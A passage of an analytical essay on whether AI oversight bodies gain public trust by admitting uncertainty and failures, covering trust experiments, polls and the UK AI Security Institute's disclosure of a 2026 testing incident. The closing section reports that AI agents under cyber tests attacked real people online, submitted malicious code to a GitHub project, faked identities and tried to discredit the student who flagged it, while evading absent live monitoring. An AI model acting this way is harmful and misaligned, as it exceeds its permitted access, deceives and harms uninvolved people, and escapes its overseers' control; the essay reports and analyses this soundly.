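People may therefore react a little worse to disagreement among scientists than to disagreement among judges, which modestly increased acceptance of an asylum ruling in Norway. They may expect judges to differ over values but expect scientists to find the answer. An AI panel's disputes will usually involve both facts, such as how capable a model is, and values, such as how much risk is tolerable. Perhaps the panel should say which kind of disagreement it had.

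Numeric ranges seem to reduce trust less than vague statements of uncertainty. Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* describes a study that presented COVID statistics in several ways to more than 10,000 participants in 12 countries. A numeric range slightly reduced trust in the statistics but not in their source. Saying only that the number could be higher or lower reduced trust in both. If an institute estimates that a model completes 30 percent of its hacking tasks, it should probably add "between 22 and 39 percent" rather than "this figure is uncertain".

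The case is harder when the whole body of evidence is poor. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* found that people trusted public health information less, and relied on it less, when they learned that the evidence behind it was of low or uncertain quality. In *Navigating doubt*, people were less willing to accept a new treatment if its effects were uncertain, whatever the source of the uncertainty. Both reactions seem sensible, because poor evidence should persuade people less than good evidence. A communicator could prevent them only by misleading people.

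### When the evidence changes

The best practical argument for admitting uncertainty is that the first announcement may turn out to be wrong. Dries, McDowell and colleagues tested this in *When evidence changes*. Their 800 participants read a fictitious public health authority's statement that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to heart muscle inflammation.

In some versions the authority expressed no uncertainty. In others it said the finding was uncertain, with or without an explanation. According to Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), the explanation was either that few people had received the vaccine so far or that it was hard to track what happened to patients. Participants then learned that new evidence contradicted the statement. Trust held up better if the authority had admitted uncertainty at the start, and explaining the uncertainty did no apparent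 harm.

Batteux and colleagues found much the same for vaccine efficacy, according to *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*. When a vaccine proved less effective than a government representative had said, trust in the representative generally fell, but it fell less among people who had first read a message expressing uncertainty.

Admitting uncertainty therefore loses little trust at the start and reduces the loss if the finding is later overturned. An AI institute would probably need this protection more than most public bodies do, because a model that seems harmless may turn out to be dangerous a few months later, once somebody has connected it to better tools. But a study of 800 volunteers who read about an imaginary vaccine is weak evidence for a general rule. People might also stop noticing the warning if an institute attached it to every result.

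### Scientists who criticise their own work

An authority's finding may be overturned even though it interpreted the available data correctly. Admitting to faulty work is harder. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) tested how people react when a scientist admits to it.

In their first experiment, 337 German speakers read an interview with a fictional psychologist, Dr. Romberg, about one of his old studies. He said either that the results were probably not quite right because the study had weaknesses, or that he had no doubts and the study had no weaknesses. He then described reforms that psychologists were discussing, such as open data, and said that he would adopt many, some or none of them.

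Self-criticism made Romberg seem more honest and well-meaning without making him seem less expert. But his attitude to the reforms mattered far more, accounting for about 36 percent of the relevant variation in ratings of his honesty and goodwill, compared with 3 percent for self-criticism. On a scale from 1 to 6, his average rating was 3.83 if he criticised his study but refused to reform, and 4.65 if he defended the study but promised to adopt some reforms. Promising many reforms had no clear advantage over promising some.

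The script partly explains the size of the reform effect. Romberg explained how the reforms would catch mistakes and make findings more reliable, but in one version he immediately declined to use any of them, which readers would be expected to dislike.

The experiment also did not show whether confession had raised trust or denial had lowered it, so the second experiment included a scientist who said nothing either way. The table gives the average ratings from 288 participants, again on a scale of 1 to 6.

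| Rating | Denied having doubts | Said nothing about doubts | Admitted doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 4.56 | 5.10 | 5.14 |
| Honesty and goodwill | 4.23 | 4.79 | 5.00 |
| Credibility of future findings | 3.63 | 4.24 | 4.28 |

The scientist who denied having doubts did worse on every measure. The one who admitted doubts did not do significantly better than the one who kept quiet, although with about 96 people in each group the experiment could have missed a small benefit. So the result gives an oversight body good reason not to claim certainty, but little reason to expect a benefit from volunteering its doubts. The admission was also very mild, since the scientist only called his earlier findings preliminary.

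Nine-tenths of the participants in the second experiment were at university or had a degree. They may know that good scientists doubt their own results, and other people might be more impressed by confidence.

In an earlier experiment that Altenmüller and colleagues describe, when a science blogger admitted to an error in a post, readers thought the blogger more honest and benevolent but less expert. The blogger had overgeneralised some results, which looks like carelessness. Romberg, by contrast, said he had spotted the weaknesses thanks to his current knowledge of methods, so his confession also suggested that he had become a better scientist. An institute that says "our new test found a flaw in our old one" might similarly do better than one that says "we misread the results".

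Scientists worry about failed replications, in which other researchers repeat a study and don't get the same result. *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* asked scientists to imagine this happening to their own work or someone else's. They overestimated the damage to the original author's reputation, and an author who admitted being wrong kept a better reputation than one who didn't. The people judging were fellow scientists, though, who know how easily a replication can fail.

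### Can news of reforms repair trust?

Romberg gained a lot by promising to change, but news of reforms across a whole field has been less effective. Altenmüller and colleagues cite one study in which learning about psychology's new transparency practices had no effect on public trust in psychological science, and another in which it lowered trust.

One explanation for the fall is that participants were surprised to learn that psychologists weren't already doing these things. Someone who hears that psychologists will now share their data may wonder what they were hiding before. Another explanation is that the text about reforms began with failed replications, whereas the comparison texts began with the history of psychology, so participants may have reacted to the failures. They may also have found the reforms too weak.

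An AI institute that announces "from now on, a second team will check every test" risks the same surprise. The announcement would be safer if people already knew about the problem, because only the remedy would be new to them.

In Verasight's *Admitting past mistakes would build trust in public health* (2025), a survey of 1,000 Americans, 35 percent said public health could best build trust by acknowledging its past missteps and changing its practices. This was the most popular answer, but people are not always good at predicting what would change their minds. The answer also combines an admission with a change in behaviour, and the Romberg experiment suggests that the change may account for most of any gain in trust.

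Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026) found that trust in the CDC's health recommendations stayed around 75 percent from 2022 to 2025, then fell to 50 percent a year into new federal leadership. If anger about unacknowledged pandemic mistakes were the main cause, trust would probably have fallen earlier, so an apology for those mistakes may not restore it.

### Who reveals the failure first

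A body that keeps a failure secret also risks having someone else reveal it. Some experiments have compared this with self-disclosure, which psychologists call "stealing thunder". Williams and colleagues used the term in a 1993 mock-trial study in which jurors heard incriminating evidence from either the defence or the prosecution. Jurors found the defendant more credible and were less likely to convict when the defence revealed the evidence.

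Later experiments have found similar benefits elsewhere. According to *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, people who confess a transgression seem more trustworthy, credible or expert than people whom a third party exposes. The paper reports one main and five supplementary experiments on how to confess when many facts are still unclear. Doctors, politicians and others seemed more trustworthy and credible, but not more expert, when they explained why they had come forward or how they had realised they had done wrong.

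This is useful for an AI institute that discovers a failure but won't understand it for weeks. It could immediately explain how it found the problem and why it is telling the public, and give the technical details later.

*Softening the blow* (2013) found that negative information about a company without a good reputation had considerably less impact when the company disclosed it than when a third party did, because self-disclosure made the company seem more trustworthy. For companies with a good reputation, it made no difference who disclosed the information.

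A body that cared only about its public support could decide whether to disclose a failure by comparing how much trust it would lose on average either way. Let *s* be the trust it loses by disclosing the failure itself, *t* the trust it loses if someone else discloses it, and *p* the probability that someone will. Staying silent loses *p* × *t* on average, so self-disclosure is better when *p* is greater than *s*/*t*. If the body would lose 4 points of trust through self-disclosure and 10 through outside disclosure, it should disclose the failure when the chance of exposure is above 40 percent.

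In *Softening the blow*, disclosing a problem themselves did well-regarded companies about as much damage as having others expose it, so self-disclosure would benefit them only if exposure were almost certain. By the same logic, the most trusted oversight bodies would have the weakest selfish reason to be open. This may not apply to an AI institute that people trust to report problems, though. Hiding one would be a worse betrayal than a shoe company's silence about a faulty shoe, so exposure would do the institute more damage.

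*Weathering the crisis* (2016) reports that stealing thunder worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the organisation was trying to persuade them. A company that says it is announcing its failures "to build public trust" may therefore lose some of the benefit.

The evidence on stealing thunder has serious gaps. Much of it concerns defendants, companies and politicians rather than public inspectors, and the experiments typically use invented scandals and measure opinions a few minutes later. Participants usually hear about one failure, whereas a body that discloses its failures over many years may have to announce dozens. People might forgive the first but begin to question the body's competence as more follow.

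Real cases are less consistent. Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared six pairs of crises in Western and non-Western countries. In each pair, one organisation broke the news itself and the other didn't. Their results suggest that this strategy may work differently, or less well, in some cultures. Crises differ in many ways besides who spoke first, so six pairs are limited evidence.

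### When people expect perfection

Some philosophers and scientists doubt that honesty about failure can build trust. Hyde argues in *Lying increases trust in science* that openness raises trust when the news is good but lowers it when the news is bad, because the public idealises science. If people believe that good scientists never have conflicts of interest, for example, a scientist who makes a routine declaration of one will look corrupt. Hyde concludes that, at present, the best way to increase trust in science is to lie.

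Hyde does not recommend such deception. Bangor University's *Why being open about science can make people trust it less* compares it to a "noble lie" and notes that most people think it is wrong. *Lying increases trust in science* instead proposes teaching people that science is fallible, so that ordinary mistakes no longer shock them.

In the vaccine experiment, bad news about a vaccine increased trust in the authorities. This seems to contradict Hyde, but the news was not about the authorities themselves. Hyde's argument is more convincing for failures and conflicts of interest, which reflect badly on the institution. The blogger's loss of perceived expertise fits the argument well, but the reaction to the scientist who denied having doubts does not, since people who expected perfection should have liked him.

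A lie also works only until people discover it, and then they learn about both the original failure and the lie. An AI institute can say in advance that its tests will miss some dangers and estimate how many, which can lower unrealistic expectations more cheaply than national science education. A later failure would then be closer to what people had been told to expect.

A more basic reply to Hyde is that the loss of trust may be warranted. Suppose people believe an institute's tests catch 99 percent of dangerous models, and the institute then reports that the tests caught only 17 of the last 20. If a clever announcement kept trust at its old level, people would be relying on tests that are worse than they think.

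But when the institute reports its own mistakes, trust in its honesty should not fall along with trust in its competence. The three missed models are equally strong evidence about its competence whether the institute or a newspaper reports them, but only the institute's own report is also evidence of its honesty. Readers made roughly this distinction when they rated the erring blogger as less expert but more honest. An experiment that combines competence and honesty into a single trust score could miss this difference, because the loss and the gain would partly cancel out.

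## What the public knows of AI oversight bodies, and how far the court findings apply

An institute that reports its own mistakes can only change the opinions of people who know it exists, and few people seem to know of AI oversight bodies. The clearest evidence is an online survey of 2,010 adults in Australia, which Talbot Mills Research ran in January 2026 for the Minderoo Foundation's Safe AI campaign. It used quotas and weights to make the sample resemble the adult population. According to the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), only 9 percent had heard anything about recent government announcements on the Australian AI Safety Institute or the National AI Plan, while 81 percent had not and 10 percent were unsure.

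Even 9 percent is probably too high for the institute alone, because the question also covered the plan. Before naming either, the pollster asked whether people had heard of any new government plans or actions on AI, and only 4 percent said yes. Of those 86 people, 37 percent couldn't say what they had heard, and about seven mentioned a national plan or strategy. None of the categories the pollster used to sort their answers mentions the institute.

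Some people also claim to have heard of things that don't exist. In *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) gave 2,187 registered voters a list of technology companies that included an invented one called Moros. About 74 percent said they had heard of OpenAI, 47 percent of Anthropic and 1.8 percent of Moros. If the same share of Australians falsely claimed to have heard of the institute or the plan, the true figure would be nearer 7 percent.

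There seems to be no published British or American poll on whether people have heard of their own country's institute. In Britain, DSIT, the department that runs the AI Security Institute, found that 97 percent of adults were aware of AI. But awareness drops quickly for anything less visible. NatCen, a British research organisation, found that 93 percent knew of driverless cars but only 18 percent knew of AI in welfare assessments. The British institute is older than the Australian one and may be better known, but it is unlikely to be nearly as well known as the Dutch financial regulator, which two-thirds of respondents in the Dutch experiment had heard of.

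### What people think once someone tells them

Talbot Mills then described the Australian institute and asked whether its approach would be effective. About 57 percent thought it would, but most of them chose "somewhat effective" and only 12 percent chose "very effective". Similarly, 54 percent thought the National AI Plan would be effective.

The survey described the institute in flattering terms, as a body that would help keep people safe, share expertise on new risks and support regulators to "uphold fair, transparent, and responsible AI use". The description left out what the institute would cost and whether companies had to cooperate with it. The campaign that paid for the survey wants enforceable rules on AI, so it had some interest in showing that people would welcome government action. But the bigger problem is that respondents were judging a few sentences about the institute's good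 intentions, and people can expect a body to be effective without accepting its right to decide.

Among Australians under 30, 17 percent had heard of the institute or the plan, compared with 2 percent of those aged 60 and over. The younger group was also more likely to think the institute would be effective (65 percent compared with 51 percent). This looks like the earlier finding that people who know courts support them more. But the under-30s were also about twice as likely to think that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so they may feel more positive about anything to do with AI.

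A British poll by the consultancy EY (2026), however, found that 43 percent of respondents trusted companies, and 41 percent trusted governments, to manage AI-related data effectively. The most frequent users of AI were often the most sceptical. Using AI is not the same as knowing about its overseers, but this finding gives reason to doubt that familiarity with AI builds trust by itself.

### Whom people want to check AI

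A large majority of Americans want someone other than the companies to check AI. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, found that 89 percent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. The same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results, and 80 percent would let the federal government block a risky system. Only 9 percent thought regulations drafted by the industry were mainly designed to protect the public.

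It is easy to support safety when a question mentions no cost, but support holds up fairly well when it does. Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 American adults in late September 2026. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a vast majority wanted AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks even if this slowed the technology down, and 74 percent didn't trust the companies' leaders. (Quinnipiac finished its interviews two days before President Trump announced a voluntary agreement under which the industry would police itself, partly through third-party assessments, so the poll can't show what people thought of that.)

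*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from CISSM at the University of Maryland, reports a similar result. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five regulatory proposals before Congress. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, majorities in both parties also preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation.

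People agree much less about who should do the checking. A Fox News poll reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) found that eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach to AI, but there was no consensus on who should regulate it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 52 percent of Americans wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15 percent wanted the states to, and 33 percent weren't sure.

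Experts do well in polls that offer them as an option. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans who should determine whether companies develop AI at expert or superhuman level. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations took the top three places, and AI companies came fourth. But people may be happy to have everyone involved, since Gallup found majorities for government regulation, for independent expert testing and for companies working together on shared rules.

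The format of a question also strongly affects the answers. TechRound reports that polling in Britain for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, found 89 percent support for an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. But when YouGov asked Britons in August 2026 how to prevent AI systems from breaking into other organisations' computers during tests, only 42 percent chose independent auditing before deployment, while 61 percent chose stricter government regulation of testing, 64 percent legal liability for companies and 24 percent self-regulation. The shares total far more than 100 percent, so respondents could pick several measures, and many who didn't pick auditing might still have approved of it if asked directly. The 42 percent is probably a better guide to how many people consider auditing a priority than to how many support it.

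### Wanting oversight without trusting the overseer

Support for the idea of oversight is weak evidence of support for an existing body. Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute that publishes an annual survey of AI trends, reports that only 31 percent of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average across countries was 54 percent, and Singapore's share was 81 percent.

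By contrast, 80 percent of Americans would let the federal government block a risky AI system. If both surveys describe the same public, at least 49 percent of Americans must support the power without trusting the government to regulate responsibly. These views can be consistent. Someone who expects officials to use the power badly might still want them to be able to stop a dangerous model, because she trusts the companies even less.

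Trust also depends on which government regulates AI. According to AI News, a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries found that a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. People abroad could therefore react quite differently to the same report about the same model, depending on whether an American or a European institute published it.

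Distrust of AI companies could help an oversight body, since people who think the companies are reckless have more reason to want someone checking them. Most Britons have negative opinions of AI firms, although YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* notes that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. But whether distrust helps depends on the reason for it. YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) asks about companies' ability to control their models and prevent their use for hacking. Someone might lack confidence because he thinks the companies are careless, and an inspector's approval would reassure him, but it wouldn't reassure someone who thinks nobody can control these models.

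People may also ask for openness without trusting institutions more when they get it. In RetailWire's *Majority of Americans Believe Businesses, Gov’t Aren’t Doing Enough on AI Standards*, 76 percent of Americans thought businesses weren't transparent enough about how they use AI. Someone who wants to see a company's test results may still lose trust after reading them, as some readers of the Dutch council's minutes did.

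In a deliberative exercise, members of the public learn about a subject and discuss it before giving their views. This can help show what people would think of an oversight body if they knew more about it, which is hard to learn from a poll. The Health Foundation's *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (2026) combines a UK-wide exercise of this kind with national polling. But participants who have spent hours on a subject no longer resemble the wider public, most of whom will only see a headline about it.

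### Why before-and-after polls can't settle the question

Polling people before and after a disclosure won't measure its effect if few of them have heard of the oversight body.

Suppose that in a national poll of 1,000 people, 90 have heard of an AI institute and 45 of them trust it. The institute then publishes its reasons for a controversial finding, and trust among the 90 rises by 9 percentage points, to about 53 people. That would be a respectable effect by the standards of transparency research. But if nobody else notices the disclosure, the share of all respondents who trust the institute rises by only about 0.8 points (0.09 × 9).

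Ordinary polls can't detect a change that small. Annenberg interviewed 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 2.5 points, with a margin of error of about 4.7 points, so opinion may not have changed. A disclosure that affected only the 9 percent who had heard of the institute would have to change their trust by about 52 points to move a national figure by 4.7 points.

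Most of Annenberg's respondents took part in both rounds, and comparing each person's two answers reduces the margin of error to about 3.7 points. To produce a change that large across all respondents, the disclosure would still have to shift trust by 41 points among those who knew of the institute. With separate random samples, each poll would need about 29,000 people even to reduce the margin to 0.8 points, the size of the change.

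Questioning only the people who have heard of the institute doesn't help much either. A survey as large as the Australian one would include about 180 of them, so the margin of error on a change between two such polls would be about 10 percentage points.

A disclosure that makes the news causes a further problem, because it changes who has heard of the institute. Suppose 9 percent of the public know of it beforehand, and 60 percent of them trust it. A widely reported failure then raises awareness to 30 percent, but only 40 percent of those who have just heard of the institute trust it. Trust among people who know of it has fallen from 60 to 46 percent, even if no one has changed their mind.

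Opinion on AI can also change quickly for reasons unrelated to oversight bodies. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose by nearly 12 points. If an institute had published a damaging report that spring, observers might easily have blamed the report for a general decline in opinion of AI.

If public legitimacy holds steady after a disclosure, that therefore doesn't show that openness is harmless, nor does a drop show that the disclosure caused it. Survey experiments solve these problems by making sure that everyone in one group reads the disclosure, but their results apply to people who have read it. An experiment could find a 9-point effect that would be barely detectable in the country as a whole if few people read the disclosure.

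### The case for applying the court findings

Few researchers have run such experiments on AI oversight. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. Only 12.4 percent used survey experiments, and 17 publications concerned AI ethics and governance, a category that includes purely theoretical work. If survey experiments were as common among those 17 as in the whole review, about two of the 17 would have used them. For now, predictions of how people will react to an AI oversight body have to rely on evidence from other institutions, and the most evidence is available for courts.

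The comparison with courts is a good one in several ways. Judges and AI evaluators are both unelected, and both claim authority because of their expertise and impartiality. Both also make decisions that disappoint someone. A panel disappoints people who think a model is dangerous if it clears the model, and the company and its eager customers if it recommends against release. Like a court, the panel needs the losing side to accept that it was entitled to decide.

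A court relies on officials to carry out its rulings, and the UK institute relies on companies and ministers to act on its findings, so neither can enforce its decisions alone. The public also seems willing to listen to experts. DSIT found that 73 percent of British adults think scientists should take an active role in informing policy debates.

The court findings most likely to apply to AI oversight bodies are those that depend on how people judge motives. The Norwegian and Portuguese experiments found that people accept judges who use discretion but not judges who act as partisans. That reaction doesn't seem to depend on a court's ceremony or long history. Citizens who learn that an AI evaluator relied partly on her own view of acceptable risk may accept that, but they probably won't if they learn she was hoping for a job at the company.

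### Where AI bodies differ from courts

AI oversight bodies have not built up public goodwill. For them, this mainly weakens the finding from research on courts that a single unpopular decision does little harm. *Bush v. Gore* and Gibson's hypothetical abortion rulings barely affected loyalty to the Supreme Court, but Americans had heard about the Court all their lives.

In a simple model, a person's opinion of an institution is the average of all the stories they have heard about it, each scored from 0 to 10. If they have heard 50 stories about a court, averaging 7, a new story that scores 2 lowers their opinion to 6.9. If they have heard only one story about an AI institute, also a 7, the same new story lowers their opinion to 4.5. Good news works the same way, so openness could change opinions of AI bodies more than opinions of courts, in either direction.

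People who know nothing about an institute may judge it by their opinion of something related, such as the government, scientists or AI itself. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries and found that general optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of a favourable view of AI. Flanders and Nungsari also warn against treating trust in regulators, companies and scientific experts as interchangeable. People may initially trust an institute more if they see it as a group of scientists than if they see it as an arm of the government, particularly in the United States.

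AI oversight bodies' lack of symbols is a smaller problem. The mechanism in positivity theory can't work without symbols, but pictures of gavels and robes didn't increase acceptance on average even for the Supreme Court.

The technical nature of AI oversight bodies' output is a more serious problem, because it makes the court findings on published reasons and dissents less applicable. Most people can follow an argument about whether employers may read workers' messages, and can see why honest judges might disagree about it. It is much harder to judge whether a test measured a model's real hacking ability. Readers who can't assess the reasons may take a split among experts to mean that nobody knows the answer. The Norwegian asylum result is therefore a better guide to disputes about how much risk to accept than to disputes about what a test found.

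AI oversight bodies also depend on the companies they check. The AI Security Institute works with AI developers and has expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind through a research agreement. Such arrangements give the institute access to expertise and models, but they would look strange in a court, where the equivalent would be a judge who ran joint projects with the defendant and could see his documents only with his permission.

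This makes it risky to rely on evidence from courts that are clearly independent, such as Norway's. If awareness is linked to higher trust only where a body is independent and accountable, as the European surveys of courts suggested, an institute that explains its work in full will also reveal how much it needs the companies' cooperation, and some readers will trust it less. That loss of trust may be warranted. The best response would be to seek a legal right of access from legislators, rather than to say less about the arrangement.

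Finally, most people will probably hear about AI bodies when something goes wrong. People who win in court have a reason to think well of the court, but when an institute finds a dangerous flaw and the company fixes it before release, the people protected from an attack don't notice. YouGov ran its August poll in response to reports of AI systems breaking into outside computers. The Dutch television series, by contrast, showed judges doing ordinary work, so any conclusion drawn from it is weaker for AI bodies. The idea that institutions gain more credit than blame is also even less convincing for AI bodies if people mostly hear about their failures.

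Incidents may not always damage the overseer, though. In that poll, 56 percent of Britons put most of the responsibility on the company that built and deployed the system, and only 8 percent on government or regulators. An institute with few powers may escape blame because people don't expect it to prevent incidents, but it would lose some of this protection if it gained the authority to block releases.

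### An experiment on both kinds of body

Researchers could test the transfer directly by giving the same dispute to a court and to an AI body. Participants would first say whether a company should be allowed to release a powerful AI model that some experts consider unsafe. Everyone would then read that a five-member panel had decided against their own view, which makes every participant a loser. The researchers would randomly assign each person to one of four versions:

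- five judges decided unanimously;
- five judges split three to two;
- five experts at a government AI institute decided unanimously;
- five experts at a government AI institute split three to two.

Both split versions would include the same short statement of the minority's reasons. Participants would then say whether they accepted the decision, whether the panel had the right to make it, and how competent and honest they thought the panel was.

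The important result would be how much more a split changes acceptance of the judges' decision than of the experts' decision. If a split raised acceptance of the judges' decision from 40 to 49 percent but left acceptance of the experts' decision at 40 percent, the Norwegian finding wouldn't transfer to AI bodies. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 9-point gap like this, the experiment would need about 970 people in each group, or nearly 3,900 in total. That is more than three times the size of the Norwegian study, but a commercial survey panel could easily supply that many people.

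Extra groups of participants could show why the two bodies differ. Some could read that the institute had a legal right to examine the model, and others that the company could withdraw access at any time. The dispute could concern a fact, such as whether the model can write working malware, or a value, such as how much risk is worth taking. Experiments with audit labels on AI products don't answer these questions, because people who read a label haven't had a decision go against them.

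Researchers can't randomly give an institute decades of goodwill, but they could send the same participants a new decision every month for a year, some with published reasons and dissents and some without, and measure their loyalty to the institute at the end. Most participants would start with almost no opinion of the institute, so the study would show how loyalty begins, which researchers can no longer observe for the US Supreme Court.

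## The UK AI Security Institute reports its own testing incident

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that AI models it was testing for hacking ability had used the open internet to target people and organisations that had no part in the test. The institute disclosed the incident within a week, paused its riskiest tests and spent about two months improving its security. Most research on self-disclosure uses invented confessions, so a real one from an AI oversight body is valuable, but a single case can't show what would have happened if the institute had kept quiet.

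### The first week

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff found that an AI agent, a model working through a task on its own, had submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. They declared a security incident and shut down every run of the test within an hour of the alert, three days after the agents' activity had begun.

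The institute published its account on 4 August, along with a longer technical report. Before publishing, it told GitHub, helped remove what the agents had left behind and contacted others the agents had affected.

It gave exact figures for the models' behaviour. Seven models had attempted the test 122 times in total, and in 10 of these runs an agent had taken "unsanctioned action" on the live internet. The institute broke the figures down far enough for readers to work out the rate for each model:

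| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The institute wrote that the overwhelming majority of runs had gone as intended. That is true of all seven models combined, but about one in five runs went wrong for Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model.

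The institute also admitted to mistakes of its own:

- It had given the agents open internet access and had been too slow to reconsider the risk as models improved.
- It had no monitoring designed to watch this test as it ran, so it learned of the problem only afterwards, from general security monitoring.
- In some runs, staff had set up the task wrongly, so that the agent had reason to think it couldn't succeed within the rules.
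- Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against people or manipulate them.

The institute added that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents, and only narrowly. Disclosing this shows that the institute was not concerned only with its image.

### Who knew first, and what the institute left out

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had already spotted the malicious code and posted a warning on the project's page. According to a Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026), two other users then insisted that nothing was wrong. Demir thought he had caught a human hacker and was shocked when the institute contacted him. The agent tried to discredit him after he posted his warning, so he must have raised the alarm before the institute shut the test down.

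The institute was nevertheless the first to say publicly that its own test was responsible, so this counts as self-disclosure. But silence would have been risky, because the code and Demir's warning had been public and someone might eventually have traced them to the institute. Even a body with no interest in honesty might have published. The institute also reported the faulty task set-up and the overdue risk review, which is better evidence of candour because outsiders could hardly have discovered either.

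SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) points out that the August disclosure named neither Demir nor the project. The institute may have wanted to protect their privacy. But the disclosure's opening summary credited only a human maintainer with catching the code, though a later passage mentioned that somebody had challenged the code publicly and that a suspicious member of the public had opened it in a safe environment. The Reuters story two weeks later would have surprised readers who stopped at the summary.

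The institute also wrote that the risk of open internet access "was judged to be acceptable" for earlier models. It disclosed its failure and gave reasons for it, but did not say in the post who made that judgment or whether anyone objected. Readers therefore can't tell whether all the staff overlooked the danger or managers overruled someone who saw it, and these possibilities should affect trust in the institute quite differently.

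### The pause and the investigation

The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it improved its security. On 1 October, nine weeks after the alert, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most testing. It said it had made the three changes it promised in August: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of how it designs tests. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, had supported the work. The institute described this work as a first phase.

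The institute published its promises in August and the results in October, so outsiders could compare them. But it was still assessing its own work. In August it had said it also intended to work with METR, the independent testing organisation, on an outside review whose scope they had yet to settle. No title on the institute's blog up to 26 October mentions that review, although METR could publish it elsewhere.

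In August the institute said it couldn't be certain whether the agent understood that its targets were real. Its next disclosure, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), investigated this by recreating the test in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results.

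These findings put more responsibility on the models and less on the test conditions, which suits the institute. Anthropic had the opposite interest, and it published its own assessment alongside the institute's. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the company called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". A company's criticism of its own product is more convincing than the same criticism from an inspector with a mistake to explain, so I'd give this agreement some weight, though it doesn't excuse the missing monitoring.

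The institute's statements about harm became firmer over the same period. The technical report, as Willison (2026) quotes it, said that "to the best of our knowledge, no real-world harm resulted". The August blog post added that some actions had a limited real-world effect, but left the details to the technical report. In October, introducing the investigation, AISI (2026) wrote that "no real-world harm was caused". Further checks may have justified the change. But Anthropic wrote that the model's actions had "impacted real people and organizations", and Demir had hoped to spend that week improving his CV. Someone who counts wasted time and attempted deception as harm could reasonably think the institute was playing the incident down.

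### Whose failure was it?

Much of the press coverage treated the incident as a failure of the models. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026), published the day after the disclosure, doesn't mention the institute in its headline. A CNN story in Egypt Independent, *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (2026), called the incident the latest example of a model "going rogue". iTnews named the company in its headline, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). In October, the headline *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) again put the model first.

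After Reuters interviewed Demir, some coverage moved the blame to the government. Reuters itself described an agent "unleashed by a British government lab". The trade magazine article by Sellers, in *An American student just outed a rogue UK government AI attack*, explained that an AI company had built the agent, but anyone who saw only the headline would think that Britain had attacked someone and that a student had exposed it. A monitoring site run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, went further. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) wrongly stated that a British government lab had developed the AI. The entry also classified the event as having caused harm. (The OECD warns that these entries don't represent its official views.)

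The institute presented the incident partly as a success. It wrote that this was "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" and that it had surfaced in a controlled evaluation. The first claim is reasonable, because nobody had expected models to behave this badly and it is useful to know that they can. But calling the evaluation controlled is a stretch, since the agents were on the open internet and nobody was watching them in real time.

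Outside experts mostly drew lessons about AI in general. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quoted the institute's figures as another case of what he calls "genie behavior". Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told Muncaster that detecting an incident after the fact "will not be enough". He was warning everyone who uses AI, but the institute had just admitted to relying on after-the-fact detection. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances...* was more sympathetic to the models, and argued that they don't necessarily go rogue on their own but that testers can easily set them up to attack.

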